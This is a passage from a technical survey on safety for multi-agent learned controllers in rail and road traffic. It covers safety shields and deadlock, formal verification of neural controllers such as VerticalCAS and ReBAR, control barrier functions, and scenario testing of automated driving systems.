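The eastbound train must wait in the loop until the westbound train has arrived there. The interlocking does not enforce this. When the westbound train is in block 5, block 3 is empty, so the interlocking lets the eastbound train enter it. The trains do not collide, because the interlocking never admits two trains to one block, but one move later both trains are stuck.

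Many real single lines have a direction lock, which prevents this deadlock by reserving the whole stretch between two loops for trains going one way. Other deadlocks can still occur, for example when two eastbound trains fill both tracks of the loop while a westbound train is approaching on the single track. All three are then stuck, even though they have obeyed every interlocking rule.

The shield only forbids moves, so a policy that holds both trains forever satisfies it. To enforce the rule that a held train moves again within 30 minutes, the model would need a minute counter for each train, which multiplies the 18 combinations by 31 × 31, to 17,298. More trains and tracks multiply the number further, and this growth is the main obstacle to shielding many agents.

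### Shields for many agents

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) introduced shields to MARL. Its central shield receives all agents' intended actions and replaces any unsafe combination, changing as few agents' actions as possible. In the paper's example, two agents move along a row of six cells. If the left agent intends to stay and its neighbour intends to move left into the same cell, the shield makes the neighbour stay too, and the neighbour receives a penalty it can learn from.

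On four small maps with two agents each, an algorithm without a shield caused between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions on average after training. With the central shield there were no collisions, and on three of the maps the agents also reached their targets in fewer steps. In tests with independent learners, raising the collision penalty instead did not reliably prevent collisions, and on two maps the agents stopped pursuing their targets.

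But ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps. They instead used factored shielding, which divides the map into areas and gives each its own shield. An agent can cross into another area only if both shields allow it, and otherwise stays where it is. In two tests with four agents, unshielded training caused about 207 and 14,419 collisions over 20,000 episodes, while factored shielding caused none. The unshielded agents earned higher rewards than the shielded ones in the test with more collisions.

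*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) uses shields that move with the agents and merge when agents come close. It offers a proof of safety, but Brorholt and colleagues object that these shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead and so do not guarantee safety indefinitely.

The remaining option is a separate shield for each agent, which needs no communication in service. This suits cars, but one car's safety can depend on what another does. Brorholt and colleagues studied a platoon of ten cars, nine of them controlled by agents, in which each car had to stay between 0 and 200 metres behind the car in front. No shield for a middle car could guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit it and bring it to a halt. Each car's shield was therefore allowed to assume that the car behind would not crash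 into it, which that car's own shield guarantees. The last car has nobody behind it, so its shield needs no such assumption.

Computing a shield for each agent was much faster than computing a central one. For three cars, the researchers stopped computing the central shield after 12 hours, with less than 3% done. When they cut the maximum distance to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the per-agent version took 3 seconds. A per-agent shield for the full 200 metres took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could use it. The shielded policies had no safety violations in evaluation. An unshielded policy trained with a standard MARL algorithm scored better on following closely (16,854 against 26,435, where lower is better), but its cars drove so close together that they risked a crash.

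In the motorway merge, each car can safely go only if the other yields, so a chain of assumptions has no starting point. If each shield must keep its own car safe whatever the other car does, both cars will yield. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this with contracts. A contract is a set of promises, one per agent, that together imply the safety requirement. For example, if the ramp car promises to yield, the motorway car's shield can let its car go.

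The promises can depend on one another in a circle, so a program checks the whole contract at once. It works backwards through the states much as in the passing-loop example, but at each state it keeps only sets of permitted actions that are safe in every combination. Each agent can then choose freely from its set. During training, a selection algorithm tries the contracts that pass this check and favours those that bring the highest reward.

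Adalat and colleagues tested the contract method on six benchmarks, including the Flatland railway simulator and a car platoon. On three of them, no ordinary per-agent shield existed for the chosen requirement. On the other three, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary shields, and came close to the results of a central shield. The plots show only reward because the proof guarantees safety, provided the model is right. The method finds the best safe behaviour only if the library of contracts includes one that permits it.

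Agents must also act on a partial view of their surroundings. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports no collisions in several settings with the better of two shield variants, while the agents still reached most of their targets. But like most of this research, it uses small simulated worlds. No experiment described here applied a shield with a proof to more than ten vehicles.

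### The German rail planner

The largest of these systems, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's planner, relies on an existing interlocking, the Advanced Protection System, for safety. The planner produces routes, speeds and stops, and sends requests to the interlocking to set points and grant movement permissions. Schneider and colleagues explain that the planner must still take the safety rules into account, since a plan that breaks them could not be executed.

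Each train is an agent. Its observation describes the tracks ahead as a branching tree, with the settings of the points and the positions of nearby trains. The tree grows exponentially with its depth, so the designers had to limit the depth, and they added a summary of the tracks, speeds and destinations of more distant trains. The policy chooses a speed from a fixed list and sets the next points. The reward is +1 for each scheduled stop and +1 for reaching the destination, and discounting makes early arrival worth more.

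Training the shared neural network took about 72 hours on 45 processors and covered 13 million steps of 20 seconds each, or just over eight years of simulated traffic. The simulator models individual points and the physics of each train. The test rail network, around Magdeburg, has 29 stations, 894 tracks and 343 kilometres of line.

Schneider and colleagues compared the planner with a simple "greedy" program that runs every train as fast as allowed and picks at random among the routes to its destination.

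| Test | Learned planner | Greedy program |
|---|---|---|
| One busy station, 10 trains, 100 scenarios | 100% of runs completed | 69% |
| Whole network, 17 to 41 trains, 72 scenarios | 94% | 14% |
| The same with a central track blocked | 94% | 16% |

The planner had probably not been trained on a blockage of that track. It moved unaffected trains aside to make room for diverted ones, and took under 30 seconds to compute an average of 42 minutes of traffic. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) says conventional methods need over an hour once there are 35 trains.

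These results are promising, but the greedy program is an easy opponent because it does not coordinate trains. The study does not assess whether the schedules are as good as those of human dispatchers or a conventional optimiser. *Improving the Efficiency and Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Deekshith and colleagues, reported in 2024 that MARL had not yet outperformed traditional optimisation on Flatland. The completion rate also does not measure punctuality. The number of trains is a poor guide to difficulty, because the planner completed 99% of runs with 41 trains, more than its average over all 72 scenarios. Schneider and colleagues say they still need a way to measure how complex a scenario is.

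In 2026 the planner is still a simulation project. If it enters service as designed, the interlocking, train detection and train protection systems will keep operating beneath it, but none of them will prevent trains from blocking one another. The greedy program left most trains stuck even though the simulation enforced the safety rules throughout.

A deadlock guard between the planner and the interlocking would help. A full shield is infeasible because there are more than 10¹²⁰ ways to place 41 trains on 894 tracks, but simpler rules may be enough. The winning entry in the 2020 Flatland competition, which used conventional path-finding, fixed the order in which trains pass each location and held trains back to preserve that order when others broke down.

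### How guards fail

**A guard can itself cause a standstill**, as with the two cars that both yield at the merge. Factored shields carry a similar risk because their default action is to stay put, which may block another agent. A following-distance rule that switches abruptly from free driving to braking at 4 m/s² can start the wave of braking that H-3 describes. Designers can reduce this risk by making the rule intervene earlier and more gently, but the cars then need longer gaps.

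**A guard can hide a bad policy.** Under a correct shield, even a policy that acts at random never breaks the requirement, so a clean collision record cannot show whether the policy is good. Suppose an update makes the network in the earlier conflict-check example err once an hour instead of once in 1,000 hours. The combined rate of dangerous failures rises from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the function drops from SIL 4 to SIL 1. Passengers would notice nothing, because the guard would still catch nearly every error. Operators therefore need to record how often the guard intervenes and treat a rise as a fault, even if nobody was in danger.

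**A shield protects only against hazards that someone has specified.** The passing-loop shield treats 2b as a place where a train can wait. If a freight train is longer than the loop, its rear still blocks the single track, and the shield will send the eastbound train towards it. The interlocking should prevent a collision, but the trains are stuck again. The platoon shield keeps cars apart but has no requirement about waves of braking. Both shields are programmed correctly, but each enforces an incomplete requirement or relies on an incomplete model.

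A safety function can rely on wrong assumptions about other vehicles. In the platoon model of Brorholt and colleagues, no car brakes harder than 2 m/s², including the lead car, which no agent controls. A real car can brake at 8 m/s². From 20 m/s it then stops in 25 metres, whereas a car in the model needs at least 100, so the proof no longer applies to the cars behind it. The safety proof of Adalat and colleagues covers a change of contract only between training episodes, when the simulation restarts. Real traffic has no such restart, so if an operator updates half a fleet, cars with different contracts may meet at a merge, each relying on a guarantee that the other no longer provides.

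*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (Riley, 2022) derives limits on the agents' actions from a simplified probabilistic model. One extension reuses parts of the old policy when the first model was inaccurate, and another adjusts the constraints as the surroundings change. Both reduce the time needed for corrections, but a person or system must still notice the error, possibly after the agents have already acted on it.

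### How much to rely on guards

The argument for relying on guards is strong where a good one already exists. Railways have long built interlockings to failure rates so low that nobody could demonstrate them for a neural network by testing. If the learned controller sits above the interlocking, engineers can improve the controller often without redoing the safety argument about collisions. An assessor then has to establish whether the network can defeat or overload the layers below, rather than whether it is always right.

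Critics can object that limiting a learned controller with a conventional guard shifts the difficulty to the guard's model and assumptions. An interlocking works well because the railway controls nearly everything in the interlocking's model, including the track, the points and the permission to move. A guard on a motorway has to make assumptions about how hard other drivers will brake and whether they will cut in. Cautious assumptions use up the road space that coordination was meant to save, but less cautious ones may be false. The guard may also rely on the same faulty sensor as the learned controller.

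For trains, the case for using guards to prevent collisions is convincing, and the open problem is deadlock. For cars, a guard is still worth having because it removes many of the policy's errors with few drawbacks. But to show that the car is safe, engineers also need evidence that the guard rarely has to intervene and that other road users behave as assumed in its design.

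## Proving that the agents cannot collide

A safety guard makes a learned controller safer without anyone having to analyse its network. Engineers can also analyse the network itself and try to prove that it never chooses a dangerous action. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give several reasons to attempt this: a network with such a proof can run without a monitor, the approach suits systems with no obvious fallback, and a failed proof can reveal faults that simulation misses.

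Much of this work started with one network controlling one aircraft. Proofs about groups of vehicles use the same tools, which are easiest to understand on a network small enough to check by hand.

### A network with two neurons

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results and a constant. Most networks in this field use rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a car's network has one input, the gap x to the car ahead in metres, and two such neurons:

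p = max(0, x − 10)

q = max(0, x − 20)

acceleration = 0.3p − 0.3q − 2

In the worked example of the following-distance rule, the car brakes at 2 m/s² when the gap is below 10 metres and accelerates at 1 m/s² when it is above 20. The car never accelerated harder than 2 m/s² in that example, and an engineer wants to prove that it never will at any gap from 0 to 40 metres. Testing cannot prove this because there are infinitely many gaps.

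One method is to compute interval bounds, the smallest and largest values that each part of the network can take. Here p lies between 0 and 30, and q between 0 and 20. The upper bound on acceleration is therefore 0.3 × 30 − 0.3 × 0 − 2 = 7 m/s², and the proof fails even though the network is fine. The bound is too high because it combines p = 30, which occurs only at a gap of 40 metres, with q = 0, which occurs only at gaps of 20 metres or less.

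Cutting the range into pieces reduces this error. Between 0 and 20 metres, q is always 0 and p is at most 10, so the bound is 1 m/s². Ten two-metre pieces cover the rest, and the bound on each is 1.6 m/s². Eleven quick calculations therefore prove the requirement.

The other method, mixed-integer programming, gives an exact answer. It is a form of optimisation in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a switch s, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For q, the engineer writes

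q ≥ 0, q ≥ x − 20, q ≤ 20s, q ≤ x − 20 + 20(1 − s)

These conditions force q to equal x − 20 when s = 1 and zero when s = 0. A solver then searches for the largest acceleration over all gaps and switch settings.

| p | q | Gaps that allow this | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 to 10 m | −2 m/s² |
| On | Off | 10 to 20 m | −2 to 1 m/s² |
| On | On | 20 to 40 m | 1 m/s² |
| Off | On | None | – |

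The true maximum is 1 m/s². But every additional neuron doubles the number of combinations, so a network with 125 neurons has about 4 × 10³⁷. Solvers discard most of them in large groups, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Interval bounds take much less computation, but they tend to loosen with every layer, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input range is cut into ten slices, three inputs need 1,000 pieces and ten inputs need ten billion.

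Claims about the size of verified networks therefore need some care. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) note that some tools scale to networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs but check only tiny fractions of the possible inputs. The largest network they verified over its full input range had 270 ReLUs.

### Following the controller through an encounter

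A network that never accelerates too hard can still cause a crash, because each action changes what the network receives next. A safety proof has to cover this closed loop. The usual approach is to compute reachable sets. A program starts with all the situations in which an encounter can begin, works out every situation that could follow one step later, and repeats. If no reachable set contains a collision, the controller is safe in the model.

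The best-known early case is ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft. ACAS X looks up its advice to pilots in a very large table, which researchers proposed compressing with neural networks. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built two simplified open-source versions. VerticalCAS advises the pilot once a second whether to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. The VerticalCAS networks take up 103 kilobytes instead of the table's 1.22 gigabytes. They give the same advice as the table only 94.9% of the time, so the researchers had to show that the other 5.1% does no harm.

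The analysis divided the possible encounters into 653,600 cells, each covering a small range of height differences, vertical speeds and times until the aircraft meet. For each cell, a tool based on refined interval bounds determined which of the nine advisories the networks could give anywhere in it. This took 52.5 million queries and about five and a half hours of processor time. A second program then worked forward from 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. From each cell, it allowed every advisory the tool had found and every pilot acceleration within stated limits.

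In the reachable set, the aircraft were never within 30 metres (100 feet) of each other vertically when they met, which would have counted as a near collision. After another 29 seconds the set stopped changing, so no later step could add a near collision. The proof for HorizontalCAS took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time, but it also succeeded, guaranteeing a separation of 319 metres.

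Julian and Kochenderfer then relaxed the assumptions to find out where the proofs break.

| System | Changed assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | The pilot's acceleration is off by up to 1.5 m/s² | Proof holds |
| VerticalCAS | The pilot's acceleration is off by up to 1.8 m/s² | Proof fails |
| VerticalCAS | The pilot reacts up to three seconds late | Proof fails until a rule blocks repeated reversals of the advice |
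| HorizontalCAS | Position errors reach 5% of the distance | Proof fails |
| HorizontalCAS | The other aircraft is as fast as one's own | Proof fails |

The calculation includes some situations that cannot occur, so a proof can fail even if the aircraft would not collide. But the case of the pilot who responds late reveals a real weakness. The network advises a descent while the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb, then responds to the climb by reversing its advice. The advice can keep reversing before the pilot acts on it, until the aircraft are too close.

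Reachable sets also become looser with every step, which makes long journeys hard to cover. Teuber and colleagues avoid this by splitting the proof in two. People first use a theorem prover to show that a rule for choosing actions is safe for unlimited time. A verification tool then shows that the network always obeys the rule. Prebet and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car that must stay at a position p > 0 and chooses a new velocity v at least every T seconds. The rule is

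p + T × v > 0

which means that the car stays on the right side of zero even if it keeps this velocity for the full T seconds. Ten metres from the limit, with T = 2, it may approach at anything below 5 metres per second. The tool only has to check the network's output for every p > 0. It does not need to simulate the car's motion, because the rule already accounts for it.

Teuber and colleagues applied this to eight VerticalCAS networks, each larger than those of the 2019 study, with the other aircraft in level flight. Two passed, in about 20 minutes each. The other six contained thousands of regions of unsafe advice. In one case, a network that had told the pilot to climb reversed its advice, and a near collision followed six seconds later. These results do not contradict the earlier proof, because the networks were different and the later study also covered encounters that begin only six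 seconds before the aircraft meet. Since the same design can pass one proof and fail another, an assessor needs to know exactly which network and starting situations a proof covers.

All these proofs either succeed or fail, and a single very unlikely path to a collision is enough to make one fail. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, instead compute an upper limit on the probability of a near collision. For each cell, the program takes the worst advisory the network might give there, multiplies the probability of each outcome by the limit for the worst cell that outcome could lead to, and adds up the results. The model includes pilots who accelerate the wrong way 20% of the time. The method splits cells only where the network's advice changes, which reduced one stage from an estimated four and a half hours to 11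 minutes. An engineer could compare such a limit with a tolerable hazard rate, but only after justifying the probabilities assumed for pilots and traffic.

### ReBAR: two learned agents

Both cars at a merge have learned controllers, whereas only one side does in the aircraft studies. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) presents ReBAR (relative backward reachability), a method for cases where both sides have learned controllers.

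The paper first explains why forward reachable sets work badly here. Suppose one agent stands still and another passes two metres to its left or right, depending on where it started. The true reachable set consists of two separate patches. To keep the calculation manageable, tools usually store a set as a convex shape, which has no holes or gaps. The smallest convex shape around both patches also covers the ground between them, where the other agent stands. The tool therefore cannot rule out a collision, although no path leads to one. Avoidance manoeuvres produce this pattern, so a policy can fail the check because it steers around others.

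ReBAR works backwards from a collision. It is based on the backprojection set, which contains all situations from which the two policies would cause a collision at the next step. This set is smaller than the set of situations from which *some* pair of actions would cause a collision, because the policies may never choose those actions.

Working backwards from a fixed obstacle is straightforward, but two moving agents can collide anywhere on the map. ReBAR therefore uses the position of one agent relative to the other, which puts every collision between them in the same region, around zero.

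A line of two cars shows how the proof works. A collision here means a gap of two metres or less. Suppose the two policies together turn a gap of g metres into one of 0.5g + 2 metres a second later, so that the gap settles towards four metres. The next gap is two metres or less only if

0.5g + 2 ≤ 2, which means g ≤ 0

The backprojection set (g ≤ 0) therefore lies inside the collision set (g ≤ 2). Cars can collide in the next second only if they have already collided, so cars that start more than two metres apart never collide. If the policies instead closed the gap by one metre every second, the backprojection set would be g ≤ 3, and cars between two and three metres apart, which have not yet collided, would do so in the next second.

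Dong and colleagues prove that if the backprojection set lies inside the collision set, two agents that start outside the collision set never enter it. The proof is by induction. Agents outside the collision set are also outside the backprojection set, so they are not in collision one step later, and the same reasoning applies to each subsequent step. Computing a single backward step is therefore enough to prove that the agents never collide, as long as they remain in the region the calculation covers.

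When the controllers are neural networks, the backprojection set cannot be computed from a simple formula, so ReBAR encloses it in a polygon. For each of several directions, ReBAR solves a mixed-integer program containing both networks to find the most extreme relative position from which a collision would follow. Each solution gives one edge of the polygon. The polygon may be larger than the true set, which can make the proof harder to obtain, but any proof obtained is still valid. The program also allows for bounded errors in the measured positions.

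The main test used two agents on a 10-by-10 map. Their networks had learned from a million examples to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, a conventional avoidance method. The polygon took about 11 seconds to compute. It did not fit inside the collision set, so ReBAR did not prove this pair safe everywhere. Although the networks imitated the conventional method closely, with an average squared error of 0.001, some arrangements led to collisions. For instance, the agents were at risk when one had to cross in front of the other to reach its goal.

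During operation, a check shows whether the agents' current positions, including measurement error, could lie inside the polygon. If they cannot, no collision is possible at the next step. The check takes about 1.4 milliseconds because it no longer involves the neural networks. One step is little warning for a car, which may need several seconds to stop. Dong and colleagues also computed polygons for up to five steps back, each of which takes about as much computation as the first.

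ReBAR checks for collisions only at whole time steps. In the main test, each agent could move one unit per step along each axis, and two agents counted as colliding if they were within one unit of each other on both axes. Agents could therefore clip each other's corners between steps even if the proof succeeds. Shorter steps or a larger collision set would reduce this risk.

### From one pair to a hundred agents

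For larger groups, ReBAR checks every pair separately. If every pair passes, no two agents in the group collide. Dong and colleagues timed this on groups of two to ten agents, whose networks had two layers of 20 neurons. Checking each pair took between 200 and 320 seconds. These agents had not learned to avoid one another, so the experiment measures how long the checks take and does not show that a group of ten is safe.

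A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten agents have 45 pairs and 100 agents have 4,950. If each pair takes 200 to 320 seconds to check, one computer would need 11 to 18 days to check 4,950 pairs. The checks are independent, so 100 computers could finish in three to four and a half hours. In operation, a central computer checking all pairs one after another would need about seven seconds, which is too long for traffic. If each agent checked only its own 99 pairs, it would need 0.14 seconds.

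The actual time would probably be longer. Each network in these tests receives the states of all agents, so with 100 agents it would have ten times as many inputs as with ten. The time per pair rose, although not steadily, from about 200 seconds for two agents to about 320 seconds for ten.

Identical policies could save most of this work. If all 100 agents ran the same network, moved in the same way and received only relative positions and speeds, every pair would be the same problem, and one calculation taking a few minutes would cover them all. A fleet with three software versions would need six calculations, one for each pairing, including each version with itself. These calculations would also address the hazard of mixed versions found in the merge analysis.

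But shared policies usually receive more than relative positions. Each agent has its own destination, so the proof would have to cover every combination of destinations. If the policy breaks ties by index number, agents 3 and 7 also need a separate calculation from agents 3 and 8, and the number of calculations rises back towards 4,950.

### When a third vehicle interferes

A proof that considers two agents alone can miss collisions, because most policies also respond to other vehicles. In the earlier example, two cars with a gap of g metres had a next gap of 0.5g + 2. If the rear car's policy also reacts to a third car close behind by moving three metres further forward, the next gap is 0.5g − 1. From a gap of five metres, the cars then end up 1.5 metres apart, which counts as a collision.

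ReBAR avoids this error. When it checks a pair, its mixed-integer program allows the other agents to be anywhere in the region and computes the arrangement that is worst for the pair. In the example, that arrangement would include the car behind, so the backprojection set would grow to g ≤ 6 and the proof would correctly fail. The pairwise proof therefore holds for policies that observe agents outside the pair, provided that each calculation includes every arrangement of those agents.

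This caution makes proofs harder to obtain. The program may place the third car where it already overlaps another, which cannot happen if the system has been safe so far. Engineers could exclude such arrangements because the induction covers all pairs at once, so each calculation may assume that no pair has yet collided. Even then, some arrangements make a collision unavoidable. A car with a lorry close behind and a stationary queue ahead may either hit the queue or be hit by the lorry, whatever its policy.

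ReBAR also assumes that every agent receives the states of all the others. Real vehicles observe only nearby vehicles, and a lorry may hide one of these. Dong and colleagues leave partial observation to future work.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the calculation of future positions with a single number, h, that measures how far a situation is from danger. It is positive in safe situations and negative in unsafe ones. The controller must keep

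rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

If h = gap − 2 and α = 0.5 per second, two cars 12 metres apart have h = 10 and may approach each other at up to 5 metres per second. At 4 metres they may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and at 2 metres not at all. This works for vehicles that can change speed instantly, but for a real car h must also subtract the distance it needs to brake. A car that closes in on another at 10 metres per second and can brake at 4 m/s² needs 12.5 metres to match the other's speed. At a gap of 12 metres its h is therefore −2.5, which means that it can no longer keep the required distance, although it has not crashed.

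Finding a suitable h by hand becomes very difficult when many vehicles interact. Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023), in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, train a neural network to represent h. They represent the scene as a graph whose nodes are vehicles and obstacle points, with links from each vehicle to everything within its sensing range. Labels on the nodes distinguish obstacles from other controlled agents, which can be expected to give way. A graph neural network can process any number of neighbours, so it can be used with larger groups than it was trained on. A second network learns to steer the vehicles so that the condition on h holds.

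The networks were trained with 16 agents and tested in simulations with up to 4,096. When the density of agents and the distance they travelled stayed constant, at least 97.1% of agents reached their goals without a collision. In more demanding tests with over 1,000 agents, the success rate was lower but stayed above 50%, while the competing methods failed almost completely.

These results show impressive scaling, but they do not prove safety. The accompanying theorem guarantees safety if h meets its conditions in every situation, whereas training checks those conditions only in sampled situations. Even a 97.1% success rate among 1,000 vehicles would leave 29 that crashed or never arrived. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their agents do not cooperate, which makes them overly cautious and can lead to deadlock. Each agent also needs to know its neighbours' velocities, which are hard to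 measure accurately. Finally, they consider it difficult, if not impossible, to verify formally that the learned networks always keep the system safe.

When the condition on h fails during operation, the method immediately adjusts the steering network's weights until the condition holds or the method reaches its limit on attempts. The network in service can therefore differ from the one that engineers tested, which would also concern an assessor.

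Later work has addressed some of these problems. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds symmetries into the networks, aiming for safe policies that each agent can run for itself. A symmetry is a change, such as rotating the whole scene, that should change the networks' output only in a corresponding way. *Scaling Safe Multi-Agent Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses a newer version of the graph-based controller and reports that manoeuvres to avoid collisions can still cause deadlocks. It addresses this by repeatedly retraining the planner that sets the agents' goals, using the results of simulated runs with the collision-avoidance controller.

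### Contracts and groups of any size

Checking every pair becomes expensive as a group grows, and adding a single agent means more checks. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which also underlies the contracts for shields, offers a way around this. An engineer proves each agent's promise separately and then combines the promises into a statement about the whole group. In the notation of Adalat and colleagues,

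⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩

means that component C guarantees G under assumption A. For each agent, A consists of the promises of all the others.

This reasoning can be sound for safety guarantees, although it looks circular. Suppose each car has a proof that it will keep its distance at the next step if every car has kept its distance so far. If any car ever failed to keep its distance, there would be a first step at which this happened. Every car would have kept its distance until then, so the failing car's own proof rules the failure out.

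The argument does not work for promises that something will eventually happen. If each car at a merge promises to go once the other has gone, both can wait forever without breaking a promise. Contracts that prevent collisions therefore do not automatically prevent deadlock.

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, apply similar reasoning to barrier functions. Every agent i has its own function hᵢ, which depends only on itself and a limited number of neighbours. The condition is

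rate of change of hᵢ ≥ Σ μᵢⱼ × hⱼ

where the sum runs over agent i and its current neighbours, and the constants μᵢⱼ for the neighbours are never negative. Suppose all agents are safe and hᵢ drops to zero. The agent's own term is then zero and its neighbours' terms cannot be negative, so hᵢ cannot fall any further. Each agent's safety rests on that of its neighbours, and theirs on its own.

Because the condition is local, a proof for a small group can also apply to a large one. If the condition holds for the first car, the last car and the cars in the middle of a platoon, it holds for a platoon of five cars or of 500, provided that the cars and their policies are the same. Zhou and colleagues transfer controllers and certificates between systems whose parts match in this way. They report certified results for simulated platoons and groups of robots, allowing for errors in the model of motion.

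They obtain the networks by alternating between training and verification. A verification tool searches for situations that violate the conditions, and the training program adds these to its data, until the tool finds none. Unlike the method of Zhang and colleagues, this one ends by checking all situations in the stated range. The number of vehicles matters less, but the size of a neighbourhood still matters. The network for a car that takes account of five neighbours has 24 inputs, four for each of the six vehicles, compared with three for the VerticalCAS networks of 2019. A companion condition, which ensures that agents reach their goals, also depends on how strongly the whole group is coupled.

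This is among the most promising results for groups of agents, since it combines learned controllers, cooperation and a formal check. But it does not cover every requirement for traffic. Zhou and colleagues mention an earlier method that proves string stability for neural controllers but not the absence of collisions, and an operator would need both guarantees.

Another gap is verifying policies with memory. A car needs memory to keep track of a vehicle that has disappeared behind a lorry. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) develops proofs for several agents with memory in an uncertain environment. According to the paper, earlier methods each had at least two of four limitations: they covered only one agent, a limited time, a predictable environment or networks without memory.

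*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that contracts are also insufficient if the interfaces between components do not preserve the meaning of the information exchanged. For instance, one car may report the distance between the two cars' centres while the other interprets the number as the distance between their bumpers. If both cars are five metres long, the receiving car would overestimate the gap by five metres, which would be dangerous even though both cars had met their contracts.

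### What the proofs leave out

**Camera images.** The networks in these proofs receive positions and speeds, or distances measured by laser sensors. Katz and colleagues state that their method will scale poorly to inputs such as images. Halving the range of each input once gives 16 cells for four inputs, but about 10³⁰¹⁰ for a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels. Engineers also cannot write down the requirement, because no formula defines which images show a lorry 20 metres ahead. The practical alternative is to assume that the vision system's error stays within a limit and prove the rest. Someone then has to support that limit with tests, and much can depend on it, as HorizontalCAS shows.

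A proof that cars cannot collide has to assume limits on what other road users do, like those behind the following-distance rule. Julian and Kochenderfer conclude that their method cannot guarantee safety when the other aircraft has as much control authority as one's own, because the other aircraft could chase one's own into a near collision. A human driver can usually accelerate, brake and steer about as hard as an automated car can, so the same problem arises on roads. The highway model of Prebet and colleagues allows reaction time and braking force to vary within limits, but it covers only a single straight lane with one other car ahead or behind.

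**Errors in the model of motion.** Suppose a wet road can make the gap in the earlier example up to e metres smaller than predicted at each step. The next gap is then at least 0.5g + 2 − e, and the backprojection set becomes g ≤ 2e. The proof holds for errors of up to one metre but fails for larger ones. Engineers can allow for these errors only if they know how large they are.

The model may also differ from the simulator in which the network was trained. Prebet and colleagues examined two networks from a highway simulator and found that the simulator was inconsistent with the written specification of the task. Even after trying to correct the inconsistencies, they found many situations in which the networks acted unsafely. The proof tools they use can generate a monitor that checks, during operation, whether traffic behaves as the model assumes. If it does not, the operator at least learns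 that the proof no longer applies.

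## Testing in simulation and checking the simulator

A simulator can run systems that are too large or messy for a proof, including ones with dozens of vehicles, policies of any size and distracted drivers. But it tests only the situations that occur in its runs. Dangerous situations are rare, and traffic has too many variables for engineers to try every combination. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this the curse of rarity. An assessor who receives a simulation record with no failures therefore has to ask how thoroughly the engineers searched for failures and whether their simulator would have shown them.

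### Choosing scenarios

Engineers often start from a list of manoeuvres that any competent driver can handle, and describe each one with a few numbers. For a car that cuts in, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use the distance d between the cars and their difference in speed Δv at the moment the other car starts to move over. If the other car then keeps its speed, the car behind must brake at

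Δv² / (2d)

or harder. When the other car is 10 m/s slower, a distance of 50 metres requires only 1 m/s², 20 metres requires 2.5, and 5 metres requires 10, which is about the limit for a car on a dry road.

Liu and colleagues compare the required braking with what human drivers did in recorded cut-ins. They leave out trivial cases and unavoidable crashes, and sample the rest more densely as the risk rises. They assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, but that this holds over a smaller range for hard cases.

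In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on 14 manoeuvres. Each manoeuvre had 33 to 99 cases. They ran each case three times, and a single collision meant failure. Autoware passed six of the 14 manoeuvres. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it had a collision in 79% of cases.

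Autoware passed the cut-in test, but it over-reacted in 81% of cases. In a line of cars with the same software, such braking might get harder from one car to the next, which is hazard H-3 from the merge analysis. A scenario with one car under test cannot show this. Controllers that coordinate should be tested in scenarios with several learned agents, including agents that run different versions of the software.

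Testing every case in a systematic grid soon becomes impossible, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of cars. One alternative is to start from real crashes. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) takes scenarios from a Chinese crash database and searches them for situations that Baidu's Apollo driving system handles badly. The search covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, far more than random testing did. But crash databases describe how human drivers fail, so they will not include cases such as two cars that stop for each other because they run the same policy.

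### Searching for failures

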